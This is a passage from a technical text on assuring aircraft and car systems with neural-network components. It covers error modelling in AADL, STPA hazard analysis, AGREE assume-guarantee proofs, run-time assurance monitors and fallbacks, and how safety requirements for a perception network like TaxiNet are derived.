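The camera's frame rate and the planner's period are design choices that the integrator can set and enforce. The network's 180 milliseconds is only a target until someone measures the trained network on the computer that will go into the car. The same applies to its peak memory, its load on the processor and its demand on shared memory while other programs are running. Measurements from a developer's workstation do not carry over to a smaller computer, which may also slow down as it heats up.

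Running time can depend on the input as well. Many image networks perform the same arithmetic on every picture, but the step that removes duplicate detections takes longer when the picture shows a crowded street. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer. Engineers should therefore include crowded scenes and long answers in the measurements, and time input preparation and output processing along with the network.

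A component may take longer in operation than it did in any test. A designer can enforce the limit by having the software discard any result that takes more than 180 milliseconds, but the planner then needs a rule for missing results.

### Tracing a plausible wrong value

AADL's Error Model Annex lets engineers trace the effects of incorrect values in messages, which the checks described so far do not cover. The annex is one of three extensions to the language in SAE International's *SAE Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) Annex Volume 1* (2025).

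An error type is a way data can be wrong, such as being missing, late or out of range. A component is an error source if an error can start there. An error path carries an error from a component's input to its output, sometimes changing its type, and an error sink is a point where the error stops. A tool follows the connections from each source and lists the errors that reach the system's outputs.

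The fragment below applies this to the taxiing system, with a range check added between TaxiNet and the controller. It leaves out the surrounding declarations.

```
-- TaxiNet
s1: error source estimate_out {Out_Of_Range};
s2: error source estimate_out {Plausible_Wrong};

-- range check: discards any position beyond 8 metres
p1: error path estimate_in {Out_Of_Range}
               -> estimate_out {No_Value};
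p2: error path estimate_in {Plausible_Wrong}
               -> estimate_out {Plausible_Wrong};

-- controller: stops the aircraft if no estimate arrives
k1: error sink estimate_in {No_Value};
p3: error path estimate_in {Plausible_Wrong}
               -> steering_out {Wrong_Steering};
```

Suppose TaxiNet outputs a position 50 metres from the centre line. The range check discards the value, so the controller receives nothing and stops the aircraft, and the error ends at `k1`. Suppose instead that the aircraft is 7 metres to the left of the line and TaxiNet outputs 1 metre. The range check accepts the value because 1 metre is a possible position. The controller then corrects far too gently, and the aircraft may leave the taxiway. The tool would report this as a path from `s2` through `p2` and `p3` to the steering.

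The range check would be useless with the real TaxiNet. Its developers scaled its outputs to the safe range, so it never produces an estimate beyond 8 metres.

Stopping a plausible wrong value requires a second source of information. A taxiing aircraft cannot move 6 metres sideways between two pictures, so a check that compares successive estimates would catch a sudden jump, but it would miss an estimate that gradually drifts from the truth. The modeller should therefore split `Plausible_Wrong` into two types, sudden and gradual, and let this check stop only the first. A comparison with satellite navigation could stop both if the satellite position is accurate enough and not wrong in the same way.

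The tool traces only the error types that an analyst has listed. If nobody lists `Plausible_Wrong`, the system in the model above appears safe. Almost any output of a learned component can be plausible and wrong, so the type belongs on nearly all of them, which produces a long list of dangerous paths. The list is most useful for showing which paths have no independent check.

### When two detectors miss the same people

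Designers often add a second detector as the independent check. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 1 percent of pedestrians, and brakes if either one sees somebody. It fails only when both miss the same person:

```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)
```

If the misses are independent, the last term is also 1 percent, and 1 in 10,000 pedestrians is missed by both detectors. If the second detector misses half of the people that the first one misses, the last term is 50 percent, and 50 in 10,000 are missed by both. Assuming independence in the second case would make the system look 50 times safer than it is, and the mistake would not show up in either detector's own test score.

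Two networks are likely to miss the same things when they were trained on the same photographs or receive images of the same scene from similar cameras. Low sun or dark clothing can then cause both to fail. Using different kinds of sensor helps, but heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner at once.

An analyst using the Error Model Annex can represent low sun as one error source with a path to each detector, so that a fault tree counts it as a single event. If low sun hides 0.5 percent of pedestrians from both detectors, the system misses at least that share, however good the detectors are otherwise. The analyst has to think of including the sun, because a model of the car's software and hardware contains nothing that points to it.

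Shared hardware is easier to find because an AADL model records which processor runs each program. If two detectors run on the same processor, both stop when it fails. The Software Engineering Institute's AADL course lists the difference between logical and physical redundancy among the root causes of system-level faults.

Developers can test for shared misses by running both detectors on the same labelled recordings. A sample of 10,000 pedestrians is enough to distinguish independent errors, which should produce about one joint miss, from the errors in the example above, which should produce about 50. The result applies only to conditions like those in the recordings.

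### Hazard analysis of a control loop

The Error Model Annex starts from errors and follows them forwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. Analysts first draw the system as a set of control loops, in which each controller sends commands and receives feedback. They then consider four ways in which each command could be dangerous:

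- The controller sends it in the wrong situation.
- The controller does not send it when the situation requires it.
- It comes too early or too late.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

For each dangerous case, the analysts look for possible causes and write requirements to prevent them. A cause may be an interaction between two components that both work as designed, so the method can find interface failures as well as broken parts.

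Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with another flown by a pilot. The network's commands pass through a backup. If a command would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of the test area, the backup replaces it with the closest safe command. A switch called the control selector passes on either the backup's command or that of a safety pilot on board. A separate monitor can give control to the safety pilot if the wingman exceeds its flight limits.

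STPA did not discover the six hazards in the study. Hobbs and colleagues drew them up beforehand:

| Hazard | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Coming too close to other aircraft or terrain | Earlier studies of piloted and autonomous aircraft flying together |
| Losing control | The same studies |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | The same studies |
| Manoeuvring hard enough to harm the pilot or aircraft | A "do no harm" rule for an automatic system that avoids the ground |
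| Losing test data | The analysts, since the test exists to collect data |
| Not carrying out the planned test | The analysts, for a similar reason |

The analysis added ways the system could reach these hazards, and several are ordinary interface failures. The backup might send a speed in feet per second when the control selector expects knots, so a command for 300 knots would arrive as 506. The backup might also take too long to finish its calculation and miss its place in the control cycle. The network might run out of time to send data to the recorder, so one requirement is that engineers find out whether the network is fast enough on the operational hardware.

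While working through the loops, Hobbs and colleagues also found that their diagram lacked some signals. They added the missing ones, including a report of the network's status to the crew and a warning when the control selector receives no command. They also found that if a crew member switches the backup off and then on again when the wingman is already too close to the lead aircraft, the backup may have no safe command to give, so the crew's display should warn them first.

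Very little of this depends on how the network chooses its commands. The study attributes dangerous commands from the network to one cause, training that ignored the safety limits. The matching requirement is to penalise such commands during training, train with the backup running, or both. In flight, safety depends on the backup and the pilot catching any dangerous command, and STPA does not prove that they can.

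Other parts of the study rested on judgements that another team could reasonably have made differently. Hobbs and colleagues sometimes found it hard to tell a hazard from a cause of one, so their rule was to ask whether an item could lead to something already on the hazard list. They name jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft, as a possible cause of losing control, but they made avoiding it desirable instead of mandatory, partly because a quick pass through it may do no harm. The backup therefore does not protect against jet wash, and the safety pilot has to watch for it. They also debated whether the backup or the crew's display should check that the wingman starts far enough from the boundary, and chose the display.

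Many of the requirements call for a "reasonable" tolerance or check without giving a number, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as being at an early research stage. The study did not include flying the test, so it cannot show how many of the identified problems would have occurred or which others the analysts missed.

### Modelling extensions for machine learning

SAE International's *AS5506 Architecture Analysis & Design Language (AADL)* lets users and tool vendors add properties and notations for analyses its designers could not foresee. An engineer could give a detector a property called `Miss_Rate` and set it to 1 percent. This would be only a label until someone wrote a program that used it, for example to calculate how often two detectors fail together. Several extensions from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to learned components, but those aimed at machine learning mostly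 add such labels.

In *Enhancing Architecture Frameworks by Including Modern Stakeholders and their Views/Viewpoints*, Moin, Badii and colleagues (2025) surveyed 61 experts and proposed new kinds of architecture description for data scientists and data engineers. *RAD-AI* (2026) extends C4, a system of diagrams for software architecture, with markings for trained models, data pipelines and monitors. Its diagrams can record the data format a model expects and how fresh the data must be. Type and timing checks need these facts, but RAD-AI documents them outside AADL and SysML, so an engineer would have to copy them into an architecture model that a tool can analyse.

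The extensions that do support checks are not specific to machine learning. One is Damera and Baras's library, and another comes from HAMR, a tool that generates executable code from architecture models. HAMR's *AADL Concepts in SysMLv2* describes libraries for writing AADL-style models in SysML v2. These libraries supply some of the embedded-software concepts that SysML v2 lacks. A model built with either extension can include a network as an ordinary component with ports.

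Zhang and colleagues' extension of SysML v2 comes closest to what a learned component needs. It lets a modeller mark a value, message or change of state as uncertain, and record where the uncertainty comes from and what it affects. In a model of a car's cruise control, for instance, they mark the cameras as possibly too imprecise and the radar as possibly blocked. They applied the extension to seven existing models and marked 115 elements as uncertain, which shows that the notation can describe many kinds of uncertainty. They say that the extension "potentially enables" analysis of how uncertainty spreads, but that this still needs evidence.

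One example gives a wheel a diameter of 33 inches with an error of 1.5 percent, and changes a constraint to accept any value from 32.505 to 33.495 inches. A modeller could write a similar range around TaxiNet's position estimate. A manufacturer can measure wheels to find their tolerance, but TaxiNet's error changes with the light, the tarmac and the aircraft's position.

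## Proving that components fit together from their contracts

A contract for TaxiNet could guarantee that the true value lies within a given range around its estimate, assuming certain light and tarmac conditions. When every component has such a contract, engineers can try to prove from the contracts alone that the whole system meets a requirement.

### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

In the definitions below, A is an assumption, G is a guarantee, M is a description of everything a component does, and the arrow means "implies".

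```
M satisfies (A, G)         if   M and A ⇒ G
(A', G') refines (A, G)    if   A ⇒ A'   and   A and G' ⇒ G
```

Under the first definition, a component whose assumption fails may do anything at all without breaking its contract.

Refinement determines whether a supplier's contract can replace the one the integrator asked for. Suppose the integrator of the helicopter warning system wants merged tracks within one second for requests of up to 50 tracks. A contract for 0.8 seconds and up to 60 tracks refines this one because it allows larger requests and requires a faster response. A contract for 0.5 seconds and up to 40 tracks is faster still but does not refine it, because the track store may send a request with 45 tracks.

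Composition combines several contracts into one for the system. If component 1 feeds component 2, their contracts secure the system's contract (A, G) when three statements hold:

```
A                 ⇒  A1
A and G1          ⇒  A2
A and G1 and G2   ⇒  G
```

The middle line covers the interface by requiring component 1 to guarantee at least what component 2 assumes. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, give the rule for any number of components. Each component's assumption must follow from the system's assumption and the other components' guarantees, and all the guarantees together must imply the system's guarantee.

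### How AGREE checks an AADL model

The Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment (AGREE) automates these checks for AADL. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2012) introduced the tool, which the avionics company Rockwell Collins and its partners developed. An engineer writes a contract for each component in the architecture model. AGREE translates the contracts and connections into Lustre, a language for programs that compute new outputs from their inputs at every tick of a clock. It then passes the result to a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every state a system can reach. If the property can fail, the model checker returns a counterexample, which lists each variable's value at every step up to the failure.

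For a system with n components, the model checker has n + 1 statements to prove: one for each component's assumption and one for the system's guarantee. The statements also have to deal with time, because a component owes its guarantee only while its assumption has held at every step so far. In the version that Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) set out in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, they look like this:

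```
for each component c:
    H(A) and Z(H(all guarantees))
         and H(guarantees of components earlier than c)   ⇒  Ac

for the system:
    H(A) and H(all guarantees)                            ⇒  G
```

H(x) means that x has held at every step up to now. Z(x) means that x held at the previous step. At the first step, Z(x) is true.

The word "earlier" refers to an order that AGREE gives the components to prevent circular arguments. Backes and colleagues describe two components that feed each other, where each assumes a positive input and guarantees a positive output. Using each guarantee to justify the other component's assumption would be circular, because both could output −1 for ever without breaking their contracts, since each receives a negative number. AGREE's order lets the earlier component rely on its neighbour's guarantee only from the previous step. If the connection has a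 one-step delay and starts with a positive value, the proof works forward one step at a time, but without the delay it correctly fails.

### A two-component example

Suppose an aircraft's speed planner reads the taxiway's speed limit and sends a speed to a brake controller. The contracts below use metres and metres per second.

```
-- speed planner
assume    "limit in range":  limit >= 0.0 and limit <= 10.0;
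guarantee "speed command":   speed >= 0.0 and speed <= limit + 1.0;

-- brake controller
assume    "speed in range":  speed >= 0.0 and speed <= 10.0;
guarantee "short stop":      stop_distance <= 50.0;

-- whole system
assume    "limit in range":  limit >= 0.0 and limit <= 10.0;
guarantee "short stop":      stop_distance <= 50.0;
```

The planner's developers allowed it to exceed the limit by 1 metre per second so that the aircraft would not brake constantly. The brake controller's developers considered only speeds up to 10 metres per second. Each component could pass every test against its own contract.

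AGREE checks three statements. The planner's assumption is the same as the system's, so it holds. The brake controller's assumption does not follow from the planner's guarantee, and the model checker would return a counterexample such as a limit of 10 and a speed of 11. The system's guarantee passes, but this check takes the brake controller's guarantee as given, so the result is valid only if the brake controller's assumption also holds.

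The engineers could fix the problem shown by the counterexample by tightening the planner's guarantee to `speed <= limit`, or by restricting the whole system to taxiways with a limit of 9. Raising the brake controller's assumption to 11 would not be enough on its own. Stopping from 10 metres per second within 50 metres takes a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and at that rate an aircraft moving at 11 metres per second needs 60.5 metres. Stopping it within the guaranteed 50 metres would take 21 percent more deceleration.

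### A flight control system

Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to a NASA design in which four computers jointly control a transport aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the average of the four signals to an actuator (a device that moves a control surface) stays within fixed bounds however many computers fail. A failed computer sends zero, and the others multiply their signals by four divided by the number still working. With three left, each sends 4/3 of its normal signal, so the average over all four is unchanged. On a laptop, the proof for the whole system took 7 seconds and the proof for the computers' shared contract took 115 seconds.

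Much of the work was turning the requirements into statements that could be proved. One requirement was to "detect and mitigate" faults, which is too vague to write as a formula. Others specified a certain score on a scale that pilots use to rate how easily an aircraft handles, which depends on their judgement. Backes and colleagues replaced these with bounds on the signals. Meeting the bounds is necessary for good handling but does not guarantee it, so the proof establishes less than the original requirements.

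The component that computes the steering commands has one guarantee in this model, compared with 11 for the one that checks sensor inputs. The proof therefore relies on very little information about how the aircraft decides where to steer. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a learned component there, although this design had none.

AGREE's timing model fits a learned component less well because it treats all components as running on the same clock. Cofer and colleagues caution that, in the 2012 version, finding no errors does not ensure that the system is correct if the real components run on separate clocks. The camera and the slower network in the braking example would need extra modelling before a proof could cover them.

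### A proof that depends on its leaves

Suppose the speed planner is a trained network, and its supplier changes the guarantee to `speed <= limit` in response to the counterexample. AGREE now proves all three statements, although the network is the same. The planner is a leaf component, meaning the architecture model does not divide it further, so AGREE has no subcomponent contracts from which to derive the planner's guarantee. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (Liu, Backes and colleagues, 2016) states that the tool assumes the lowest-level contracts are true and that engineers have to verify them by other means.

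AGREE has a separate check, called realizability analysis, that can detect leaf contracts no component could meet. For example, if a contract required the planner to send a speed of at least 5 metres per second and also obey a limit of 3, the contradiction would let a model checker "prove" almost anything about the system. Realizability analysis cannot show that a particular network fails a contract that some other component could meet.

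For conventional software, Liu and colleagues check each leaf component's design against its contract by translating the contract into a form that a second model checker can use. They demonstrated this on Simulink designs for an infusion pump and an aircraft's wheel brakes. Simulink is a graphical programming environment, so the model checker had explicit logic to examine. A trained network has no such logic, so showing that it meets its contract requires other evidence.

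Sometimes a designer can enforce the guarantee instead. A line of ordinary code after the planner could replace any speed above the limit with the limit, and any negative speed with zero. A reviewer can check that line, and the proof then holds whatever the network does. This works because the code can compare each speed with a known limit. It would not work for TaxiNet's position estimate, which can be wrong and still look plausible.

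### Contracts for a pilot and an automated copilot

Two studies with overlapping teams examine systems whose leaf components are a person and software that gives advice. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) modelled a small passenger aircraft for city flights. Three sensors (satellite navigation, a laser scanner and an inertial unit) report the aircraft's position. The automated copilot treats a sensor as reliable if the position it reports roughly agrees with that from at least one other sensor. Otherwise the copilot warns the pilot, who decides whether to stop using the sensor.

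The model includes a contract for the pilot, which guarantees that the pilot will answer "agree" or "disagree" to every warning. Nobody can guarantee what a person will do, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat this as expected behaviour to test in a simulator. The display can enforce some of these expectations, for example by disabling the abort-landing button when the aircraft is not landing.

AGREE proved nine properties of the team. For example, the sensor in use never changes if the pilot disagrees with a warning about it, and the copilot can never trust exactly one sensor, because when two sensors agree, both count as trustworthy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues stress that these results hold only if the copilot and the pilot both satisfy their contracts.

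They then checked the actual copilot, which they had written as rules in a system called Soar. A translator turned the rules into input for another model checker, nuXmv, and they ran 50 queries on two emergency scenarios. They list nine errors from the whole process: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. In one of the design errors, the copilot did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before switching to it, although its contract required this. The AGREE proof about the team, though valid, therefore did not apply to the copilot they had built.

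Another mistake, a variable with the wrong type, made some properties pass that should have failed, so a successful proof deserves some suspicion. The team could compare the copilot with the contract only approximately, because it had designed the two in parallel with different interfaces and had to match each requirement to its nearest equivalent by hand.

Rules made this second check possible, and the 2021 copilot learned nothing. The follow-up, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, adds a copilot that learns when a pilot wants warnings. It divides each sensor's error into four ranges:

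| Error range | What the copilot does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Never warns |
| Level 1 | Learns from the pilot's answers |
| Level 2 | Learns from the pilot's answers |
| Safety | Always warns |

When the pilot accepts a warning, the copilot receives a reward that makes similar warnings more likely, and a rejection makes them less likely. The AGREE contracts specify the copilot's behaviour in the normal and safety ranges and require the pilot to answer within a set time, but they do not cover how much an answer changes later warnings. Ganeriwala and colleagues write that this depends on the learning algorithm, which their architecture model does not represent. A copilot that ignored the pilot's answers, or learned the opposite lesson from them, could therefore satisfy the same contracts.

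This is a sensible way to divide the problem, because the contracts are strict where a wrong choice would be dangerous and leave the rest to learning. Whether the copilot learns correctly then has to be shown by experiments, which are harder to interpret. Ganeriwala and colleagues trained the copilot with a scripted pilot who wanted a warning whenever the error reached level 2, but their table of preferences describes a pilot who wants warnings about satellite navigation at level 1 and not at level 2. They conclude that the copilot learned the pilot's preferences, but because the two descriptions differ, it is unclear what the copilot should have learned.

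The formal analysis produced a clearer result about the pilot. Ganeriwala and colleagues used a tool that adds faults to AGREE models to remove the guarantee that the pilot answers. The analysis then found a two-step counterexample in which the aircraft keeps using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one is available. In such cases, the copilot they built switches sensors by itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold.

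### A contract model of taxiing

Pinto and colleagues wrote contracts for an aircraft that taxis from a gate to a runway. A route generator chooses the taxiways, a trajectory generator turns the route into a path, and a trajectory follower steers along it. A state estimator reports where the aircraft is. The aircraft must follow the centre line, stop before marked "hold-short" lines and stay within limits on speed and acceleration.

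The contracts have two views, so that each can use a suitable language and tool. The protocol view describes the order of events. For example, the route generator assumes that it receives no new take-off command until the last one is complete, and that the components below it eventually report every route as finished. It guarantees that it will answer each command with a route and report completion afterwards. From these contracts, the OCRA tool can check that every take-off command eventually leads to a "done" signal. This property sets no deadline, so it would hold however long the aircraft took.

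In the functional view, which describes the data, the route generator guarantees a connected sequence of taxiways from the aircraft's position to the runway. The components below it guarantee that the aircraft stays within a set distance of the centre line along that route. The route generator's guarantee supplies the assumption of these components, as in the speed and brake example. Pinto and colleagues encoded both contracts, and the system's contract, for a solver that checks logical formulas.

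A route may have any number of hold-short lines, and checking every number separately would never end, so Pinto and colleagues use induction. They show that the contracts fit for a route with no stops, and that if they fit for some number of stops, they also fit for one more.

Errors add up through the lowest layer of the model. If the state estimator is always within 1 metre of the true position, and the follower keeps the estimated position within 2 metres of the path, the aircraft stays within 3 metres of the path. A network such as TaxiNet would have to meet the estimator's bound. Pinto and colleagues see no way to refine "compute the cross-track error" into an exact relation between images and numbers. Testing can at best support a statement such as "the network keeps its error bound with a probability of 99 percent, in conditions like those of the tests".

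The composition rules cannot use that 99 percent, because each line of the proof needs a guarantee that always holds. Pinto and colleagues therefore call for contracts that include probabilities, and for ways to calculate from them how likely the system is to meet its requirements.

They also never combined the two views formally. They built the models so that the views should not conflict, but no tool checked this. Even the simplified models took a lot of expert work, and small changes can mean redoing it. For example, if the aircraft also had to avoid obstacles, it might stop partway along a path, so a plain "done" signal would no longer be enough and most of the contracts would need revision. When a check fails, the solver's answer refers to the encoded formulas, and an engineer has to work out what it means for the aircraft.

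*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop of specialists, suggests that these problems are still open. It describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and lists components with unknown internals among the things that are hard to model. Machine learning is "not central" in eight of the 11 case studies it compares, so most of the practical experience with these methods comes from systems in which learning plays a small part. For a firefighting drone that finds flames with cameras, the open problems still include uncertainty in perception and the assurance of sensing that uses machine learning.

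### Replacing trust in the network

Run-time assurance avoids the need for a strong contract on the learned component. A monitor checks the system while it operates. When a safety condition is about to fail, the monitor switches control to a simpler component that engineers have verified. The backup in the formation-flight study worked this way, replacing a network's dangerous commands.

The technique also works with a human in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that it would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on why the pilot was flying into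 the ground, and a monitor can likewise guard against a network's errors without identifying their cause.

A monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer brake in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set from which the system can stay within the rules indefinitely.

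For example, contracts can express this for the taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the centre line. In this example, a satellite-based monitor measures the aircraft's position, and the fallback is to brake to a halt. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | None | None |
| Limits on speed and heading | The limits work whatever TaxiNet reports | The aircraft drifts sideways at no more than 1 m/s |
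| Position monitor | The satellite signal is good | The measured position is within 1 m of the truth |
| Switch | A new measurement arrives in every cycle | Braking starts within 0.5 s of reaching the threshold |
| Brakes | The tarmac is dry and the drift is at most 1 m/s | The aircraft drifts at most 2 m further before it stops |

The threshold has to leave room for every one of these bounds:

```
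threshold  =  8 − sensing error − drift speed × delay − drift while braking
           =  8 − 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 2
           =  4.5 metres
```

If the monitor measures 4.5 metres, the aircraft may actually be at 5.5. It can reach 6 metres before the brakes start to work and 8 metres before it stops. The proof doesn't rely on any guarantee from TaxiNet, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, as long as the other parts stay the same.

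All the other entries in the table still need evidence. If the delay is really 1.5 seconds, the aircraft can end up 9 metres from the line, off the taxiway. If the monitor uses the same camera as TaxiNet, low sun may cause errors in both. The bound on drift also needs a mechanism to enforce it. The largest heading error in TaxiNet's requirements is 35 degrees from the line. At that angle, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second drifts sideways at 2.9 metres per second. To keep the drift below 1 metre per second at that speed, something other than the network has to hold the heading within about 11.5 degrees of the line.

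The brakes may not behave as their model predicts, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees from a model become invalid when the real system differs from it significantly. One remedy is to model a range of behaviour, such as braking on both wet and dry tarmac, but this increases the margin and makes the monitor intervene more often. The fallback of stopping the aircraft must also be safe. It usually is on a taxiway, but an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of another.

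### The taxiing demonstration

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, built such a system around a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents it as a demonstration of how several techniques could ensure the safety of an aircraft with a learned component. The system ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a site for the research programme that supported the work.

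Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three ways of checking the aircraft's position without the network:

| Monitor | How it estimates the position | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional edge detection | When the satellite monitor is missing or less accurate |
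| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

The order follows from how errors grow. If the velocity measurement is off by a constant 0.1 metres per second, the estimated position is off by 6 metres after a minute. The vision monitor therefore resets the satellite monitor's position from time to time. If the acceleration measurement is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is off by 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor is therefore useful only for a short time after another monitor has given it a starting position.

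A component called the monitor selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager uses this estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, and commands it to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to produce a better estimate and the monitors time to reach higher confidence. This helps with the system's second goal, which is to avoid needless stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and its result helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

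The proof of the architecture has two parts. AGREE checked the assume-guarantee contracts in an AADL model of the system. A separate tool generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both components meet their specifications. These components make the safety decisions, and the proofs give their leaf contracts much better support than a network's would have. Cofer's slides do not list the properties that AGREE proved or the bounds assumed for each monitor, and the value of the result depends on both.

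For the tests, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and had to guide the aircraft at 16:00, while another had learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides show individual runs and give no count of trials, late interventions or unnecessary stops, so they show that the mechanism can work against a realistic fault but not how often it would.

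Cofer himself questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because several sensors can measure the aircraft's position. The aircraft still needs the network to stay neatly on the line, since a monitor with an error of 1 metre is only accurate enough to stop the aircraft before it leaves the taxiway. The argument is weaker for a network that recognises pedestrians, because a trustworthy check on what it misses would also have to recognise pedestrians.

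### Flight tests on an F-16

The most recent flight evidence concerns the fallback more than the monitor's sensing. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Guardrails on the VISTA, a modified F-16. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from its current state. While the predicted flight stays well within the limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes in more of the backup's commands until the backup has full control. This avoids the sudden change of control that a simple switch produces.

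The team flew 14 scenarios in five flights. The limits covered acceleration, minimum and maximum altitude, and the boundary of a permitted area, sometimes in combination. In some scenarios the pilot tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues, who developed the system, report that it kept the aircraft within these limits every time.

These results make it more credible that a fallback can keep a fast aircraft within its limits despite hostile commands from any source. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially one as low as the standard Hobbs and colleagues cite for commercial aviation, a single catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A human pilot gave all the commands, so the flights did not include a learned controller. The limits also concerned quantities that an aircraft's instruments measure directly, which are much easier to monitor than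 obstacles in an image.

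## Deriving what a perception network must never report

An engineer who writes a contract for TaxiNet has to decide how wrong its estimates may be. An error of 2 metres does little harm when the aircraft is on the centre line, but could be disastrous at the edge of the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the limits from the rest of the system. They remove the camera and the network from the model, let the estimates take any value, and calculate which ones could lead the aircraft into danger. This gives a requirement for any perception network used in the system, without needing images or knowledge of how the network works.

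The controller and the aircraft's dynamics stay in the model as finite transition systems, which are lists of states with labelled moves between them. A label can be a true position, an estimate or a command. The analysis starts with the perfect-perception check that TaxiNet's controller passed. Pasareanu explains in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that this check comes first because any failure with perfect estimates is a fault in the controller or dynamics, which engineers can fix before they consider errors in perception.

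### An aircraft with three positions

Suppose an aircraft can be at the left edge, in the centre or at the right edge of a taxiway. The controller moves it one step right when the network reports "left", one step left when the network reports "right", and not at all when the network reports "centre". The table gives the aircraft's next position.

| True position | Report "left" | Report "centre" | Report "right" |
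|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Centre | Left | Off the taxiway |
| Centre | Right | Centre | Left |
| Right | Off the taxiway | Right | Centre |

Only two of the nine combinations take the aircraft off the taxiway, so the requirement allows the other seven. Three of those are correct reports and four are wrong ones. For example, the network is allowed to report "left" when the aircraft is in the centre. That error sends the aircraft to the right edge, but it can still come back.

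A network that always reports "centre" also meets the requirement. With this network, the aircraft never corrects its position, but in this model it never leaves the taxiway either. The requirement covers only safety, so engineers need a separate one for following the centre line.

### The algorithm

Larger models have too many combinations to check by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues automate the search with an algorithm adapted from one published in 2002. It computes the weakest assumption, meaning the least restrictive condition on the network that keeps the system safe. The algorithm has five steps:

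1. Add an error state, and redirect to it every move that breaks the safety requirement. In the example, a move left from the left edge now leads to the error state. The algorithm also hides the commands, because they pass between the controller and the aircraft without involving the network.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a hidden command or a change of true position leads to an error, the state before it becomes an error too, because the network cannot prevent that move. The search stops at estimates, which the network does control. In the example, the state just after a report of "right" at the left edge becomes an error.
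3. Make the system deterministic, so that each sequence of labels leads to a single state. If a sequence could lead to several states, the algorithm merges them, and the merged state is an error if any of its members is.
4. Complete the system by giving every state a move for every label. The added moves lead to a "sink" state in which anything is allowed. They stand for events that cannot happen in the model, such as a jump from the left edge to the right edge in one step, so there is no need to restrict them.
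5. Remove the error state and every move into it. The remaining moves form the assumption.

The main theorem states that the result, A, is exact:

```
for every perception component N:
    N satisfies A   if and only if   the system containing N is safe
```

The modelled system is therefore safe if and only if the network always satisfies the assumption. This equivalence holds when the assumption refers to both true positions and estimates.

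The proof also requires true positions and estimates to alternate, as they do when the network gives one estimate for each new position. Step 2 forbids an estimate if the next change of position would be an error. This is justified only if the perception component then receives that new position, so that the error occurs. A network that skipped pictures would need a different model.

### The requirements for TaxiNet

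The simplest version of the TaxiNet model divides the taxiway into three positions. The centre extends 2.7 metres to either side of the line, and the left and right positions cover the rest, out to 8 metres. The model also has three headings, which are turned left, straight and turned right. Straight covers about 11.7 degrees to either side. The controller can steer left, steer right or go straight. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and can reach seven of the nine combinations of position and heading without an error.

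The network can report any of the nine combinations, and each command follows from three of them. The controller steers left, for example, if the report is "right, straight", "right, turned right" or "centre, turned right". A dangerous command therefore rules out three reports at once:

| True state of the aircraft | Dangerous commands | Forbidden reports |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | None | 0 of 9 |
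| Centre, turned left | Left | 3 of 9 |
| Centre, turned right | Right | 3 of 9 |
| Left, straight | Left | 3 of 9 |
| Right, straight | Right | 3 of 9 |
| Left, turned left | Left, straight | 6 of 9 |
| Right, turned right | Right, straight | 6 of 9 |

A second algorithm turns the assumption into requirements on single pictures. The last row of the table becomes:

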